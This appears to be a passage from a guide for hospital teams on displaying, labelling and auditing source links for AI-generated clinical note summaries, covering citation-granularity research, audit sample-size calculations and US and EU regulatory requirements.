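A hospital has to decide what the display shows its doctors before it can test the summary statement "Apixaban stopped" on them. Each choice about the display depends on what they have time to check.

### The whole note or each statement

Colouring the whole note by importance suits a doctor who will read it anyway and wants to know where to start. A link for each statement is easier to check, because the doctor only has to compare one line with one passage.

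For a generated summary, the team should therefore start with links. If it also flags possible omissions, it should give them a different colour and label. Otherwise, the penicillin sentence, highlighted in yellow, would look like a source for some line of the summary.

### How much text to highlight

A single highlighted sentence is quick to read but may not give enough context. If the highlight falls on "She should not restart it before clinic", the doctor still has to find out what "it" is.

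In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters completed 585 tasks, citing chunks as they wrote. Larger chunks contain more text, which would give them an unfair advantage, so the researchers compared only statements that cited about the same total number of sentences. Another language model judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks with relevant information, and recall measured whether the cited chunks together supported the statement.

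In 16 comparisons, one for each combination of model and range of cited text, the smallest chunks never had the best F1 score. Chunks of four or eight sentences scored best in 12, and chunks of 16 or 32 sentences scored best in the other four. The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when it cited 16 to 31 sentences per statement.

| Task | 2 sentences | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
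| Questions that combine facts from several articles | 0.315 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.901 |

The evidence for a summary statement tended to be one long passage, which large chunks kept together. Answering the questions required separate facts from different places, and large chunks added irrelevant text between them.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a long chunk as correct if any of it is relevant. Recall, which does not have this bias, also peaked below the largest chunk size in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the advantage of medium-sized chunks is probably real but smaller than the F1 scores suggest. None of the documents was a clinical note, and the models chose their own citations, so links based on attention weights may behave differently.

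Discharge notes also mix prose with lists. With eight-line chunks, a statement about one drug would highlight eight drugs in a medicine list, and the eight-sentence note in the heat-map example would turn entirely yellow. A hospital could choose one chunk size for narrative sections and another for lists. When Wang and colleagues used half of their data to choose a chunk size for each task, F1 on the other half was 23% higher on average than with single sentences.

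The researchers did not measure how long people take to check a citation. When they judged 200 statements themselves, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and they had to search for the relevant part in chunks of 16 or more sentences. A sensible compromise is to highlight the matching sentence and open the note with the surrounding paragraph visible. If a line of the summary has several sources, the display should show all of them.

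The display should also show the date of each source. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates, and separate documented facts from the model's interpretation. When a summary mentions a medicine, the display should also list the other sentences about that drug.

### When to show the marks, and in how many shades

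Marks that are always visible save clicks, but a summary with colour on every line can look as if someone has already checked it. In the *HoT* experiment, visible highlights made students accept more wrong answers. Marks that appear on request avoid this, but doctors then tend to request them only for lines that surprise them.

The team can treat lines differently according to the harm an error would do. Haimovich and Fazel want clinicians to verify medicines, doses, allergies, negation and laterality (left or right) before signing a note. The display could print the source sentence under each of these lines, so that a doctor would see "Sister stopped apixaban last year after a fall" without clicking. The other lines need only a small marker that opens the source.

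When colour shades are used to show how strong a link is, the same shade can represent very different scores, as the heat-map example showed. A plain mark with a tested threshold is easier to explain. Shades are worth adding only if an audit finds that darker links are right more often, which the team can check by grouping the audited links by shade.

### When the program finds no source

A program with a threshold can leave a line unmarked, but the doctor then cannot tell whether the program found no source or never searched for one. The display should therefore show "No source found in this note".

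Haimovich and Fazel propose excluding output that can't be traced to source data. That rule suits a draft that a doctor will sign, because an untraceable statement would become part of the record. In a summary meant only for reading, deleting the statement could hide something true and important, so a visible warning is safer.

Some correct summary lines, such as "No anticoagulant at discharge", have no single source sentence. For these, the display could link to the whole medicine list and show "Not found in this list", so the doctor knows what to check.

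### What the label claims

"The AI based this on" is a claim about influence, so a supplier needs ablation results from the same model and similar notes to justify it. It also implies that the model used nothing else.

"Possible source, please check" claims only that the program found a passage that might support the line.

In the case of the sister, the label "The AI based this on" would be true but could reassure a hurried reader. "Possible source, please check" prompts the reader to compare the two sentences.

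Doctors may stop noticing the second label's request if it appears on all thirty lines of a summary, so the team could explain the request once at the top and label each link "Possible source". The request does not transfer responsibility for errors to the doctor because, as Haimovich and Fazel point out, clinical oversight does not remove the duties of the supplier or the hospital. Claims about influence belong in a separate view for developers and auditors, next to the test results.

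### What to ask the supplier

A demonstration will not show how a product makes its links, so the hospital should ask for the method in writing.

If the highlights come from attention weights, the team should ask whether those weights come from the model that wrote the summary and how the supplier combines the attention heads. If they come from similarity scores, it should ask how the supplier chose and validated the cut-off. If the model cites its own sources, the team should ask whether another program checks that each cited entry exists and supports the summary line.

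The contract should let the hospital export the summaries, links and click logs, each with the version of the software that produced it. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, the prompt or a threshold, because any of these changes can alter the links.

### An audit routine

The first audit should come before any doctor relies on the display. The hospital can run the tool on recent notes without using the results in patient care.

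The auditors choose notes at random from each type of case, such as surgical stays, long medical stays and transfers from other hospitals. They then choose lines at random from each note's summary, including lines with no link. Sampling lines that doctors complained about would help find faults, but would exaggerate the error rate.

Two clinicians then independently judge each line of the summary. They first compare it with the whole note, with the highlights hidden so that a convincing highlight cannot sway them, and then with the highlighted text alone.

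| Whole note supports the line | Highlighted text supports it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The line and the link are sound |
| Yes | No | The link is wrong or incomplete, and the doctor may reject a true line |
| No | No | The line is unsupported, and the link gives the doctor a chance to notice |
| No | Yes | The link hides conflicting evidence and seems to confirm an error |

The last result is the most dangerous. For example, an audit that looked only at the highlighted text would count the link between "Continues apixaban" and the copied day 5 entry as correct.

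A third clinician can settle disagreements, but the team should still report how common they were. If the two clinicians disagree on 8% of lines, an estimated error rate of 5% depends heavily on who judged the lines.

For perhaps 50 of the lines, the auditors also test influence, by ablation if the model is open or by changing facts, such as a dose, if it is closed.

To test the doctors and the display together, the team plants errors in test summaries kept separate from live records. These errors include "continues" in place of "stopped", a wrong dose, or a relative's history presented as the patient's. Some summaries should omit an allergy. Doctors review the summaries in their usual time, some with highlights and some without, and the team compares how many errors they catch and how many correct lines they reject.

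The same test can compare the two labels. If doctors catch 50% of the errors with one label and 65% with the other, the test needs about 170 judgements per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if each doctor makes several judgements.

Once the display is in use, the hospital logs which links doctors open and which lines they correct. A low click rate is hard to interpret, because doctors may trust the summary, may not need it or may have found the links useless. Corrections undercount errors, because doctors correct only the errors they notice. The logs are more informative when the team combines them with the audit. If the audit finds 20 faulty medicine lines in summaries that doctors have already used, and the logs show that doctors opened the links for five of those lines and corrected three, then the doctors caught 15% of those errors.

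### How many lines to check

Suppose the team expects errors in about 10% of lines and wants a 95% confidence interval of 3 percentage points either way. With p as the expected rate and E as the margin, the number of independent lines it needs is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}=\frac{3.84\times 0.1\times 0.9}{0.03^2}\approx 384$$

This covers only the overall rate. If one line in ten is about a change of medicine, the sample will contain about 38 such lines. Four errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate from about 4% to 24%. The team should sample extra lines about medicine changes and report them separately.

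If an audit of 300 independent lines finds no errors, the upper 95% limit on the true error rate is still about 1%. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At that rate, about 26% of thirty-line summaries would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently.

Lines from the same note are not independent. A confusing note or a misread medicine list can spoil several lines at once. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

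$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of lines per note, and ρ measures how strongly errors are correlated within a note. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the lines in a note are right or wrong together. The table assumes a ρ of 0.1, which auditors can replace with the value they measure in the first audit.

| Lines per note | Multiplier | Lines needed | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
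| 1 | 1.0 | 384 | 384 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 538 | 108 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 730 | 73 |

Because each note takes a long time to read, checking five or ten lines per note will usually take less work overall than checking one. If the team ignored the correction and checked 384 lines at ten per note, its margin of error would be about 4.1 percentage points instead of 3.

The correction also matters when no errors are found. If 300 error-free lines came from only 30 notes, with ten lines sampled from each, the upper limit for the share of notes with an error in their sampled lines would be 9.5%.

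### When to repeat the audit or switch the tool off

The team should repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt, linking method, threshold or hospital's note templates change. Running the old and new versions of the tool on the same notes makes differences easier to detect, because the difficulty of the notes stays the same. Each audit should also include some new notes, in case developers have tuned the tool to the old ones.

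Haimovich and Fazel suggest setting the conditions for suspending a tool in advance, such as a serious error caused by the system, an error rate above a set limit or a product update that nobody has validated. They also want hospitals to record the product version with each incident and to have a fallback procedure. They note that the evidence they reviewed does not establish whether such measures reduce harm.

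The team has to allow for sampling error when it compares the audited error rate with its limit. If the limit is 5% and the audit finds an error rate of 10% with a margin of 3 points, even the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so the team should suspend the tool. If the audit finds 6% with the same margin, the team needs to check more lines before it can tell whether the error rate exceeds the limit. A single dangerous link may justify suspension regardless of the overall error rate.

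### US rules on reviewing the basis

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four conditions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

Under these conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient.

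The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among functions that are not devices if they meet all four conditions. One example is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a professional assemble discharge papers. A tool that condenses a finished note for a family doctor is similar, so it probably falls outside the device rules if it meets the other conditions. It would not qualify for this exclusion if it analysed the chest X-ray instead of the radiologist's report, or if it gave recommendations to the patient.

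In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the review condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A summary intended to guide urgent treatment in an emergency department could therefore be a device even if the same display is not one in a family doctor's office.

A highlight alone does not meet the FDA's recommendations for the review condition. These include a plain-language account of how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in validation. The FDA also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the patient and indicate missing or unexpected data. Source links help with the patient facts, and a "No source found" message helps show what is missing.

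In one of the guidance's examples, a tool that recommends follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because the user cannot see which key variables influenced its recommendations. This comes close to requiring evidence of influence, so a supplier that presents source links as the basis of a recommendation should expect requests for ablation results, although the FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review.

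The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. This bias includes failing to act because the system gave no prompt, which could happen when a summary omits the repeat blood test.

### US rules for certified record systems

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for record systems, sets separate rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These describe the tool rather than the source sentences in a patient's record, and cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, and how its developers validated and maintain it.

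ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the requirement applies to predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of a product certified for decision support. Mondaq's legal commentary, *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, says language models will probably count if such a developer supplies them and they support decisions. A summariser built into a certified record system could therefore be covered, while one that a hospital built for itself probably would not be.

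The requirement is about to end. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that a new rule eliminates these "model cards". ONC scheduled the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), for publication on 28 October 2026. It takes effect 60 days after publication, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027. The old requirement is still in force in early December 2026, but a hospital that signs a contract now should write the questions about training data, validation and known risks into it.

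### The EU AI Act

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether a system is "high-risk". Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed for effective human oversight, which includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. Neither article prescribes source links or attention highlights, but a display that encouraged doctors to accept unsupported lines would fit poorly with Article 14.

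These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. A summariser's high-risk status depends on whether its intended purpose makes it a medical device or a safety component of one, and on whether the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Under the amendment, functions solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not make a system a safety component.

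Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and teaching doctors what a highlight does and does not mean would be a sensible part of that. The Act's separate transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. One requires providers, with some exceptions, to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark identifies text as AI-generated but does not help a doctor find its source.

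A hospital that buys a high-risk system before the postponed dates may not get the full protections when those dates arrive, because the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
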